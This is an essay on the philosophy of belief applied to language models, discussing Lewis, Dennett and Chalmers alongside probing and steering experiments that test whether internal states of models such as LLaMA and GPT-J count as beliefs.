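Lewis's argument identifies mental states with physical ones, but it doesn't show that there is a separate physical state for each belief. Some philosophers think there is. On their view, thinking uses an inner language, and to believe that the Melbourne suburb of Collingwood is east of its neighbor Fitzroy is to have a sentence with that meaning stored in the right way. Lewis compares a page of writing with a map. You may be able to cut out of the page a strip containing only the information that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, but any piece of the map that shows this will also show other things, such as the suburbs' shapes and the border between them.

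Lewis thinks that if our beliefs are like a map, then "beliefs" is a bogus plural: "You have beliefs the way you have the blues". He adds that a neural network may be even less like writing than a map is, and closer to a hologram, where each fragment keeps a blurred version of the whole picture. He does not claim to know which comparison is right, and says that folk psychology leaves the question open. In a 1986 letter that Elliott quotes, he recommends that philosophers with a theory like his work with "fairly total states" of belief.

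Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, objects that the plural "beliefs" is genuine, because it refers to the propositions a person believes, and one map can represent many propositions. This seems right about the word, but it does not refute Lewis's point about causes. We could count having some inner map or other on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy as "one belief". Lewis does not object to this usage, but he denies that such a belief could occupy a causal role, because a huge variety of maps would qualify.

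A probe that tests for one proposition at a time could still work on a system like this. We can tell from a map whether Collingwood is east of Fitzroy by comparing two positions, and a probe could learn to make a similar comparison between activations. Its output could be correct even though no part of the network was the belief about Collingwood. By Lewis's argument, the state that plays the role of belief would be the whole map, and the probe would detect one feature of it. To show that this state was a belief, researchers would have to study what the whole map does, which is much more work than checking one direction in the activations.

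They also shouldn't expect to find propositions inside the network. As Elliott explains, Lewis compared the content of a belief to a number on a temperature scale. A hot stove has no number in it, but we assign numbers to temperatures because the relations between the numbers match the relations between the temperatures. Similarly, we assign propositions to mental states because this helps us keep track of what the states do.

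### Is Lewis an interpretivist?

Reference works usually group Lewis with the interpretivists. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* covers him along with Davidson and Dennett. Elliott calls this classification a myth. On the usual reading, Karl's beliefs consist in patterns of behavior in response to evidence. Lewis rejected a similar view in 1994 because it left out inner states that cause behavior, writing "I too am a robust realist about beliefs and desires". In a 1991 letter he called his own 1974 paper "too behaviouristic". He explained that the paper began as a conversation with Davidson, in which he had granted too much common ground. Elliott concludes that Lewis used the principles of interpretation to summarize the normal causal roles of beliefs and desires, not to define Karl's beliefs directly.

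The evidence that Lewis rejected this view is overwhelming. But the 1983 postscript that introduces the calculator also contains a sentence that fits the usual reading, because it sounds very much like interpretivism. Lewis writes there that for Karl to believe himself a fool is for the best scheme for interpreting his kind to assign him that belief. The difference is that Lewis's scheme assigns beliefs to inner states across a whole kind, and an individual has a belief by being in the right state. Elliott grants that Lewis counts as an interpretivist if the label covers everyone who thinks that standards of rationality help to define belief, but sees little use in a label that broad.

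The objection to probes depends less on the label than on the premise that a system's total behavior fixes what it believes. Lewis rejects that premise for individuals but accepts something close to it for kinds of system, because he thinks a state counts as a belief only if it normally has the right causes and effects, including effects on behavior. So he would judge a probe by how the state it detects works in general, without requiring every reading to fit the behavior of the system it came from.

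### From Karl to computers

Chalmers adapts Lewis's problem by giving the interpreter the computational facts about an AI system instead of the physical facts about Karl. These include the system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and the interpreter also has relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers calls the task of working out the system's propositional attitudes from these facts computational interpretation. He calls the wider project of explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions "propositional interpretability". Nobody will ever have a list of Karl's particles, but researchers have the weights of many models and can record their activations.

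Chalmers sets the long-term goal of a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgment, with a degree of belief of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. The log could never be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its activations. Its weights would encode inactive attitudes, which are like your belief that Paris is the capital of France while you are asleep.

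Anyone building a thought log needs to know what makes an inner state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two main ideas in philosophers' theories about this. The first, information, is that a state represents something if, under the right conditions, it reliably occurs when that thing is present. Some cells in the visual system represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such an edge is in view. The second, use, is that a state represents something if it drives further processing and behavior directed at that thing. A state can carry information that the system never uses. For instance, a model's activations might differ reliably between texts by left-handed and right-handed authors without the difference affecting anything the model writes. Lewis's role for belief involves both ideas, since a belief has to arise from suitable evidence and lead to suitable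 action.

Probes mainly test whether information is present in a model, so researchers need further tests to find out whether the model uses it. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. Their probes could tell from the activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black piece on square e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves that suited the changed board. This is much better evidence that the network uses the information than a probe's score alone. It also suggests that researchers can alter some inner maps one part at a time, which makes the Othello network a more favorable case for single-proposition probes than Lewis's street map.

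Other researchers start from how a model uses its internal states. Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where the language model GPT-J stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. They scrambled the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Paris", and then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. When they edited the layer they identified, the model put the tower in Rome and even advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. But when others prompted the edited model with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. If you moved the tower to Rome on a map, you would find it there whether you started from the tower or from the city. So the edit probably changed how the model continues certain phrases about the tower, without fully changing where the model takes the tower to be.

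Chalmers also notes that, in practice, each proposition usually needs its own probe. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly got around this by training one probe to pick out names, another to pick out countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together the probes can read off that Greg lives in Italy, although nobody trained a probe for that proposition. They work only for the kinds of fact that the researchers chose in advance, so a log built this way would miss any other kind of belief.

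## Must beliefs be written in the head, according to Dennett?

Chalmers's thought log would list a system's beliefs as separate entries. Dennett thought such a list could be accurate even if nothing inside the system matched its entries one by one. On his view, a belief is part of a pattern in the system's behavior, and we find the pattern by treating the system as a rational agent. The system's internal workings must somehow produce this pattern.

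### One chess computer, three stances

Dennett introduced this approach in *Intentional Systems* (1971), with a chess-playing computer as the main example. To predict the computer's reply to your move from the physical stance, you would work out the state of every component, apply the laws of physics, and trace the effects of your move through the circuits. This would work in principle, but the calculation is hopelessly long. The physical stance helps mainly when something goes wrong. For example, you don't need to know chess to predict that a flooded computer won't reply.

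From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume the machine will do what its makers designed it to do. Most people can predict an alarm clock this way without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. If you had the chess program, you could carry out its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move. For a strong program this is nearly as impractical as working through the physics, because the program may examine millions of positions before it moves.

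The intentional stance avoids these calculations. You assume that the computer knows where the pieces are, wants to win, and will choose a sensible move given what it knows and wants. If you have left your rook where its bishop can safely take it, you expect it to take the rook. The prediction takes a second or two, but it is riskier than the others because it can fail if the program plays worse than you assumed. Even when the stance doesn't single out one move, it narrows the choice. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have anything in their favor.

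### From lecterns to people

In 1971 Dennett wrote that the predictions are the same whether we call the computer's information "beliefs" or something else. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he made the bolder claim that any system whose behavior we can predict reliably and abundantly from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense. On this view, the system believes whatever the most predictive interpretation assigns to it.

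This is meant to exclude cases like the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and made up the belief to fit. A thermostat is a little better as a candidate, since we might credit it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little ties its states to heat in particular. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that notices shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and it makes more sense to say that its states are about heat. Dennett finds no point along the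 way where real belief begins.

Dennett's view requires a believer to have a complicated inner organization, because nothing simpler could be predictable in so many ways, but it doesn't specify what form that organization must take. Critics object that the view requires too little, since a machine that looked up all its replies in an enormous table might count as a believer.

To find the best interpretation, we start with the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have. It should believe the truths that matter to it and that its experience has given it a chance to learn. We then adjust for mistakes, each of which needs its own explanation. Davidson's principle of charity works in a similar way, but according to *Interpretivism and norms* (Curry, 2020), Davidson wants the interpretation that makes the subject most intelligible as a rational agent, while Dennett wants the one that predicts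 best.

Curry imagines a priest and a deacon who disagree about a parishioner. She comes to mass every Sunday and professes her faith, but she says in Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". The deacon concludes that she doesn't believe in the resurrection, and the priest concludes that she does. According to Curry, Davidson would say that at least one of them is mistaken. Dennett would side with whoever predicts her behavior better over the years. If they predicted it equally well, he would say that there is no further fact about whether she believes in it.

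### What physics would leave out

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this view by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict everything we do, particle by particle, without thinking of us as having beliefs. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. It seems to follow that we are believers only from the point of view of creatures with our limitations.

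Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something that is really there. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also saw that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they wouldn't understand what had happened. Dennett then has a Martian compete with an Earthling. Both hear Mrs. Gardner tell a caller on the phone that they can bring the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the path of every vehicle the car might meet, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

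Researchers who have a language model's weights are much like the Martians. They can calculate its response to any prompt without referring to beliefs. But they can't tell from the calculation for one prompt that a quiz question, a request for travel plans and a question in French will all lead the model to name Canberra. Someone who attributes to the model the belief that Canberra is Australia's capital can predict all three responses.

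In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anybody has noticed the pattern. His examples are pictures made of 900 dots, with black and white stripes ten dots wide, in which a program has changed some of the dots at random. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot. If 1 percent of the dots are wrong, it is much shorter to describe the stripes and list the nine exceptions. The list takes about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to locate any dot. If 25 percent are wrong, even the most efficient code needs about 730 bits for the exceptions. At 50 percent the picture is pure noise, and no description is shorter than the dot-by-dot one. An attribution of belief is likewise a short description of behavior, and it can be worth having even if it gets some of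 the behavior wrong.

The same article uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbors are on now, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise is off. Five cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which moves diagonally across the grid, one square every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rule, but someone who tracks them can predict a good deal without working out every cell. A large enough arrangement of cells could play chess, and the quickest way to predict it would be to ask what a good player would do. These patterns would exist even though the cell-by-cell description was complete.

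Dennett adds that some abstractions are more useful than others. Nobody can find a chair's center of gravity by taking the chair apart, but the concept is useful in physics. His "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. Beliefs resemble centers of gravity in this respect, because we could hardly predict one another's behavior without them.

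### The queen that comes out early

In 1977 Dennett reviewed *The Language of Thought*, in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language. In the review, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1981), Dennett describes a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival's program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

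Suppose a chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores positions higher when its pieces attack more squares. In the middle of an empty board a queen attacks 27 squares and a knight only 8, so bringing the queen out tends to raise the score. The scoring rule and the way queens move would therefore make the program tend to bring its queen out, although no instruction mentions doing so.

Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that representationalists need explicit representations only for thoughts that occur and cause something, such as the program's evaluation of a particular queen move. The rules by which one thought leads to another can be implicit in the machinery. So Fodor can say that the program never thinks its queen should come out early, though it thinks in a way that brings the queen out early. This seems a fair account of the chess program, but we also credit people with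 beliefs that have never crossed their minds. In his review, Dennett gives the example that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. You have presumably believed this for years, though you probably never had the thought. Fodor could say that you were only disposed to have it, and Dennett would reply that having a belief often amounts to no more than such a disposition.

The example also suggests a limit on probes. A probe learns from a contrast, but the program's tendency to bring the queen out early is present in every position, so there might be no state that comes and goes with it. To find where the tendency came from, a researcher might have to compare versions of the program or work out the consequences of its scoring rule.

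If a language model played chess this way, a researcher could give it the sentence "The queen should come out early" and read a truth score from its internal states. The score could be low even if the model brought its queen out early in every game. In *True Believers*, Dennett distinguishes beliefs from "opinions", which are roughly bets that a particular sentence is true. The truth score might then be evidence of the model's opinion about the sentence, while its play would be evidence of what it believed about queens.

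### Reading the brain as if it were a text

In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), Dennett asked whether a scientist could one day decode a person's brain and read off their beliefs. He took the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to say no, on the ground that people's beliefs are whatever makes sense of their life story. This view is sometimes plausible. Suppose Jack Ruby, who shot Lee Harvey Oswald, had claimed in court not to know that the gun was loaded. Given what we know about Ruby, it is hard to see how a neurologist could have confirmed his claim.

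Sam's case is harder. Sam, a reputable art critic, praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. He may know they are mediocre and do it out of love, or love may have blinded him to their faults. If he knows, he will deny it to his grave, so his life story fits both explanations. Most of us feel that one of them must be true, and that the answer must be in Sam's brain. A scientist might match Sam's brain states with the beliefs he shows openly, then use the matches to decipher the beliefs he conceals. Researchers do something similar when they train a probe on labelled sentences and then apply it to one without a label.

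According to Dennett, the scientist would have to find a systematic code, so that someone who has learned part of it can work out the rest. He illustrates this with a row of nine light bulbs, which can show 512 patterns, enough to represent the numbers 0 to 511. If the bulbs use binary notation, anyone who knows the system can read a pattern they have never seen. If someone assigned the numbers to patterns at random, the bulbs would carry just as much information, but an observer would have to learn each pattern separately. The differences between symbols must also be simple enough for an instrument to detect.

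The decoded sentences must mostly agree with one another and with what the person openly believes. Otherwise, Dennett says, the discovery would be like finding the Lord's Prayer in the freckles on someone's back. Some mechanism in the brain must also use the writing to guide action. Dennett cites research on locusts, whose nerves carry accurate information about the position of their wings. When experimenters replaced these signals with random ones, the locusts flew just as well.

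Dennett also asks whether a scientist who could read brain writing could use it to insert a belief. Suppose someone rewires Tom's brain to try to make him believe he has an older brother in Cleveland. A friend in a bar asks whether Tom has any brothers or sisters, and he mentions the brother. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may be baffled and take it all back, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. In neither case has the scientist given him a new belief, because a belief needs many others to fit with it. The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome in GPT-J had a similar partial success, changing some of the model's answers but not others.

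Dennett's other main argument is that we have too many beliefs for the brain to store each one as a sentence. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett considers this far too few, because besides knowing that salt is sodium chloride, we know that salt is not green and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. The brain might store a core of sentences and deduce the rest when needed, but the mechanism that did this would need information about which core sentences were relevant and what followed from them. If the brain stored that information as sentences too, it would need another mechanism to use them, and so on without end. So the brain must hold at least some of its information in another form.

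### Which parts apply to probes

Most of Dennett's requirements also apply to neural networks, where researchers can test them more easily than in a brain. If a probe works on new kinds of sentence, that is evidence that the code is systematic. The Othello experiment showed that changing the activations for a square changed the network's moves, which is the kind of evidence that was missing for the locust's wing signals. Researchers can test for coherence by checking a probe's scores against one another and against everything else the model does.

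The argument from quantity applies to claims that a model stores a sentence for each belief, but a probe doesn't require the model to do so. Researchers can use a probe to test "A grain of salt is smaller than an elephant" on a model that has never processed that sentence before.

Dennett distinguishes a person's beliefs from their judgments, which are thoughts that occur at a particular moment. Judgments have a definite wording and come one at a time, so he finds it more plausible that they are written in the brain. Beliefs can be vaguer and change without any inner sentence. Someone watching a shell game has a belief at each moment about where the pea is, but presumably isn't writing and erasing "It's on the left" in their brain. A judgment can also misrepresent a belief. If a scientist decoded Sam's last thought as "My consolation is that I fathered a great artist", Sam might still have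 been deceiving himself. A truth probe reads what happens while a model processes one sentence, so its output looks more like evidence of a judgment than of a standing belief.

Dennett ends by doubting the intuition about Sam. If both explanations predict Sam's behavior equally well, and even decoding his judgments doesn't show which is right, perhaps he doesn't determinately have either belief. Dennett may conclude this too soon, because Sam's life story includes only what he actually does. We could also ask what Sam would say about one of his son's paintings if he saw it unsigned and didn't recognize it. An interpretivist who relies on total behavior should accept Dennett's conclusion only if the two explanations make the same prediction in every such case.

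### Networks with no separate beliefs

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks have no beliefs because they have no separate states that could be beliefs. In their view, ordinary psychology treats beliefs as distinct items that we can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. It also allows one belief to lead to an action while another plays no part. Alice may have had two reasons for going to her office, to send e-mail and to see her research assistant, yet have gone for only one of them.

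They then trained a small network on 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur". It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, and it learned to give a high output for true sentences and a low one for false ones. A second network learned the same sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed throughout, and no group of weights stored the additional fact. In such networks, every weight can contribute to every answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that it makes no sense to ask which stored belief produced a given output. If human memory works the same way, they argued, then ordinary psychology is false and people don't have beliefs either.

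One response is that each belief is a pattern of activations, which can be distinct even if the weights are not. Ramsey, Stich and Garon replied that activations last only while the network is processing an input, but people keep their beliefs when they aren't thinking about them. The success of truth probes doesn't answer this objection, because they read activations too.

Dennett rejects the claim that ordinary psychology requires beliefs to be stored items in the head. His *Two Contrasts* (1991) separates the craft of predicting people by their beliefs from theories about how it works. Someone can be good at the craft and wrong about the theory, as a good cook can be wrong about chemistry. If ordinary psychology is a craft, it doesn't require stored items. Henry has lost one belief if he no longer goes to the refrigerator for the keys but otherwise behaves as before, whatever has changed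 in his brain. By the same standard, the two small networks differ by one belief, because they give the same answers for the 16 sentences and only one has learned the seventeenth.

Alice's two reasons are more of a problem for this reply. Suppose she would have gone even if the assistant had been ill, and also if she had already sent the e-mail. People still tend to think that only one of the reasons may have moved her, and a representationalist can explain this by saying that one inner state caused the trip and the other did not. Dennett would look for some further difference in what she would have done, such as going to the computer before the assistant's desk. If there were none, he would have to say that nothing made one of the two her real reason. Many people find that hard to accept, and it is a fair point in favor of representationalism.

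### What Dennett can accept from a probe

Dennett thought that the inside of the head was relevant. In *True Believers* he distinguishes two questions about why the intentional stance works. The first is easy to answer for human beings, since evolution designed us to be largely rational. The second is how the machinery produces rational behavior, and Dennett said that nobody could yet answer it. He expected some version of Fodor's inner language, loosely interpreted, to prove correct, but he insisted that this was a hypothesis about the brain and not part of what it is to believe something. In a later talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, he was more sceptical, and denied that beliefs could be stored like a library of sentences.

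An internal reading can therefore help explain why a pattern of behavior holds. The Othello experiment helped explain a network's choice of moves, and Dennett can count the activations that track the pieces as representations. But in his view, an inner state is a representation only because of the part it plays in regulating the system's behavior.

A reading of a model's internal states can also be used to forecast its behavior from the design stance, sometimes better than interpretation can. Suppose a model has named Canberra in every test so far when asked for Australia's capital, but a probe suggests that it will name Sydney when the question is buried in a long legal document. If researchers follow up on this forecast and the model does name Sydney, they should revise their account of what it believes, because the old interpretation now fits its behavior less well. If the model names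 Canberra there too, and everywhere else they can think to ask, they should conclude that the probe was wrong.

Dennett would not use a probe to choose between two interpretations that predict total behavior equally well. If someone used a probe to find out which of Sam's two possible beliefs a model had, as the scientist hoped to do with Sam's brain, Dennett would accept that the probe had detected a real difference between two ways of producing the same behavior. He would deny that this was a difference in belief, whereas a representationalist could say that the probe had detected the belief itself.

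## How do researchers decide that an internal state is a belief?

Researchers can train a probe to detect almost anything that a model's activations carry information about, such as the language of a text or the mood of a film review. To claim that a probe detects belief, they need a way to tell beliefs apart from the model's other internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests, which they call accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They designed the tests for language models because they think the methods for measuring people's beliefs don't work well on these models.

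### Limited behavior and open internals

Decision theorists can measure belief without looking inside anyone's head. They can find out whether you think rain is more likely than snow tomorrow by letting you choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. They can find out how confident you are of rain by asking you for a probability and paying you by the Brier score, a rule from weather forecasting. If you report the probability *x*, you get 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't.

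Suppose you are 70 percent confident. You would earn 79 cents on average by announcing 0.7, 70 cents by announcing 1, and 75 cents by announcing 0.5. In general, if your real confidence is *p* and you announce *x*, you would earn 1 − *p* + *p*² − (*x* − *p*)² dollars on average, which is largest when *x* equals *p*. So anyone who wants the money has a reason to announce their real confidence.

A language model can't spend money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that models have preferences, and they note that a model's only behavior is to produce text. Models also lack the evolutionary and cultural history that lets people assume so much about one another. But researchers can see every weight and activation in a model and change any of them to observe the effect, so Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that we should look inside the model.

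Levinstein and Herrmann had argued in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), that asking the model directly doesn't help much either. A model asked "What do you believe?" can give an answer that suits its training, whether or not the answer reflects any inner state. They add that the answer can be affected by anything the prompt includes or leaves out. Economists have a similar problem with people, who may treat the wording of a question as a hint.

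The claim about limited behavior has since weakened, partly because of Smolin and Wilder's results. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models artificial choices between two options with graded attributes to test whether a systematic structure lies behind a model's choices or the model only imitates the reasons people give. Some models now also work as agents that run code and send e-mail. But access to a model's internals would be valuable even if the behavioral evidence were good.

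Some critics think language models have no beliefs to find. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, for example, argued that a bare language model has no notion of truth because all it does is predict sequences of words. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching the goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet we track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text could likewise come to track the truth because doing so helps it predict. They don't claim that any model does this, only that we have to investigate to find out.

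Researchers hope to find an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism with which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or gives it a degree of confidence, and then uses that tag when generating text. A state can meet each of the four tests to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it does on them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

### Accuracy

The first test is whether a probe's output is mostly right about things the model should know. If a model can plan a trip around Europe, then the state we identify as its beliefs should represent Paris as being in France and Vienna as being in Austria. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because a model's true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. If a state is often wrong about such things and the model does well anyway, something else must explain the success, and we have no reason to call the state a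 belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein compare this test with Davidson's principle of charity. Someone interpreting a stranger starts with obvious things, such as the chairs in the room, and someone testing a probe likewise starts with simple facts about capitals and animals. They admit that Lewis's version of charity, which allows for reasonable mistakes, is philosophically more attractive, because someone who controlled a model's training text could give it many reasonable but false beliefs. They still choose accuracy because it is easy to check simple facts, such as whether Vienna is in Austria, and hard to work out which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet ought to believe.

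As a result, researchers can test accuracy only on sentences whose truth nobody seriously disputes. They can't use "Most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins" or "String theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity", although we would like to know whether a model believes claims like these. The true sentences among the undisputed ones also share many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and repeated in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth could pass the accuracy test.

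### What happened when the sentences said "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that this is a real danger. They followed up work by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had compiled about 6,000 statements on six topics, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth to check that the probes had found something more general than facts about animals or cities, and the results were good.

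Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the procedure on Meta's LLaMA 30b and added 10,000 statements about capitals. Their probes classified statements about scientific facts with 81 to 83 percent accuracy, depending on the layer, though they had not been trained on any such statements. When the researchers negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing.

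Levinstein and Herrmann tried to fix the probes by adding the original scientific facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The probes had now been trained on the plain version of every test sentence, but they still got only 53 to 60 percent right. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in plain statements but not elsewhere.

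Lennart Bürger and colleagues later offered an explanation. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Bürger's team found two truth-related directions in models' activations, one that separates true sentences from false ones in general and another that is sensitive to whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

A toy example shows how the second direction could mislead a probe. Suppose each sentence yields two activations. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 for true affirmative sentences and −2 for false ones, with the signs reversed for negated sentences. If a researcher trains a mass-mean probe on affirmative sentences only, its direction is the true average (1, 2) minus the false average (−1, −2), which is (2, 4). This probe gets every negated sentence wrong. For example, a true negated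 sentence has the activations (1, −2) and scores 2 − 8 = −6, so the probe classes it as false. If the researcher trains the probe on equal numbers of both kinds, the second activation averages out, the direction becomes (2, 0), and the probe classes every sentence correctly.

The real probes were more complicated than this, and the extra training did improve them somewhat. But the 550 negated statements were only about 3 percent of the training data, which may be one reason they didn't help more. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier using Bürger and colleagues' approach distinguished clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94 percent accuracy in Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model.

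So the negation result no longer shows that probes can't find truth in a model, but it did change what researchers look for. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as a reason to care more about how a probe performs on new kinds of data than on data like its training set.

### Coherence

The second test is whether the beliefs a probe attributes to a model are coherent. If the probe gives a high score to "Paris is in France", it should give a low one to "Paris is not in France". It should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and give the same score when the two halves are swapped. Sentences that mean the same thing, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", should also get the same score. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for some incoherence, since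 people are incoherent too.

This test also comes from interpretivism. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Davidson and Lewis both treat some coherence as a precondition for having beliefs at all.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even or odd number of stars, but a model's degrees of belief in the two possibilities should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to train probes without labels. They gave a model pairs of sentences, one the negation of the other, and trained a probe to give the two sentences scores that add up to 1.

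A probe could satisfy this condition by always giving 0.5, so the method also penalizes a probe by the square of the lower score in each pair. That penalty is 0.25 for scores of 0.5 and 0.5 but only 0.0001 for scores of 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the scores toward 0 and 1 even when the model is unsure, so they can't be its degrees of belief. At best they show which of the two sentences it believes. Burns and colleagues often got more than 80 percent of the answers right this way.

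When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to their negated pairs, the probes satisfied both conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent, about the same as guessing. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for sentences without a "not" and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe was detecting the word "not" rather than truth. Exactly one sentence in each pair contains that word, so detecting it satisfies both conditions. Levinstein and Herrmann had used Burns and colleagues' procedure for removing such differences from the activations beforehand. It didn't work, though they think a better procedure might.

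They also argue more generally that no such procedure could be enough. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't must add up to 1, just as the probabilities of truth and falsehood do. The same holds for any other property we might combine with truth. Requiring the scores to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some of these properties, but far from all.

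A model can also easily be coherent by not committing to answers. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) proves that a model with no ability to reason can get a perfect coherence score by giving each claim and its negation the same probability of one half or less. In the paper's experiments with Llama-3 models, the larger model was more coherent than the smaller one but committed to far fewer answers.

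### Uniformity

A probe passes the third test if it works the same way whether the sentences are about cities, numbers or job applicants. Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" probe failed this test because it got most of the "smaller than" sentences wrong.

Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical reason for the requirement. We want to read a model's beliefs about matters where we don't know the answer, or don't know what the model thinks, and we can do this only if a method that works on capital cities also works there. They acknowledge that the requirement goes against the spirit of theories that say belief needs no inner representation. If a model tracked truth about numbers in one way and about cities in another, they would say that it had beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. An interpretivist would have no reason to call these beliefs second-rate.

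Herrmann and Levinstein expect the standard for uniformity to change as methods improve. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers when the sentences are logically more complex. This makes sense if the model first computes whether "A" and "B" are each true, then combines the results to evaluate "A and B". If researchers understood this process well enough to predict the right layer for each sentence, their method could be uniform even though the layer varied.

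Current probes appear to depend heavily on how familiar the wording is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) measures how often probes score a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. For Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights, the rate was 94 to 98 percent on statements in their original form. It fell when the researchers transformed the statements to look less like ordinary text. They estimated how ordinary a statement looked from how often its short sequences of words occur in a large collection of writing.

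This could be a fault in the probes, or the models could lose track of what is true when the phrasing is unusual. We could find out by questioning the models in the unusual phrasing. If they answer correctly, the probes are at fault. If they struggle, the probes have detected that the models' beliefs are unsettled.

### Use

The last test is whether the model uses the state as it would use a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why this matters with the example of an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by predicting the opposite of what the uncle predicts. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he trades on his own bad predictions. A probe is like the nephew because it is trained to give correct outputs, so it will use any helpful information in the activations, whether or not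 the model uses that information.

Researchers test whether a model uses a state by steering, which means changing the activations while the model is running, usually by adding or subtracting some multiple of the probe's direction. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine steering a model's activations for "75 is bigger than 50" toward falsehood. If the model then starts to get comparisons wrong, that is evidence that it was using the state. In a similar experiment, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, swapped the activations that seemed to represent truth with those that seemed to represent falsehood, and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed.

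*Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a probe can succeed where steering fails, because a model may carry information it doesn't use. Steering can also work for the wrong reason. If a large change to the activations makes a model's answers worse, this may only show that the researcher has damaged the model.

An experiment is more revealing if the state affects a behavior that we would expect from that belief in particular. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) comes close to this. It studies what makes a model take back an answer it has just given, using probes for whether the model takes its answer to be correct. The probes scored wrong answers as correct when the model stood by them and as incorrect when it took them back.

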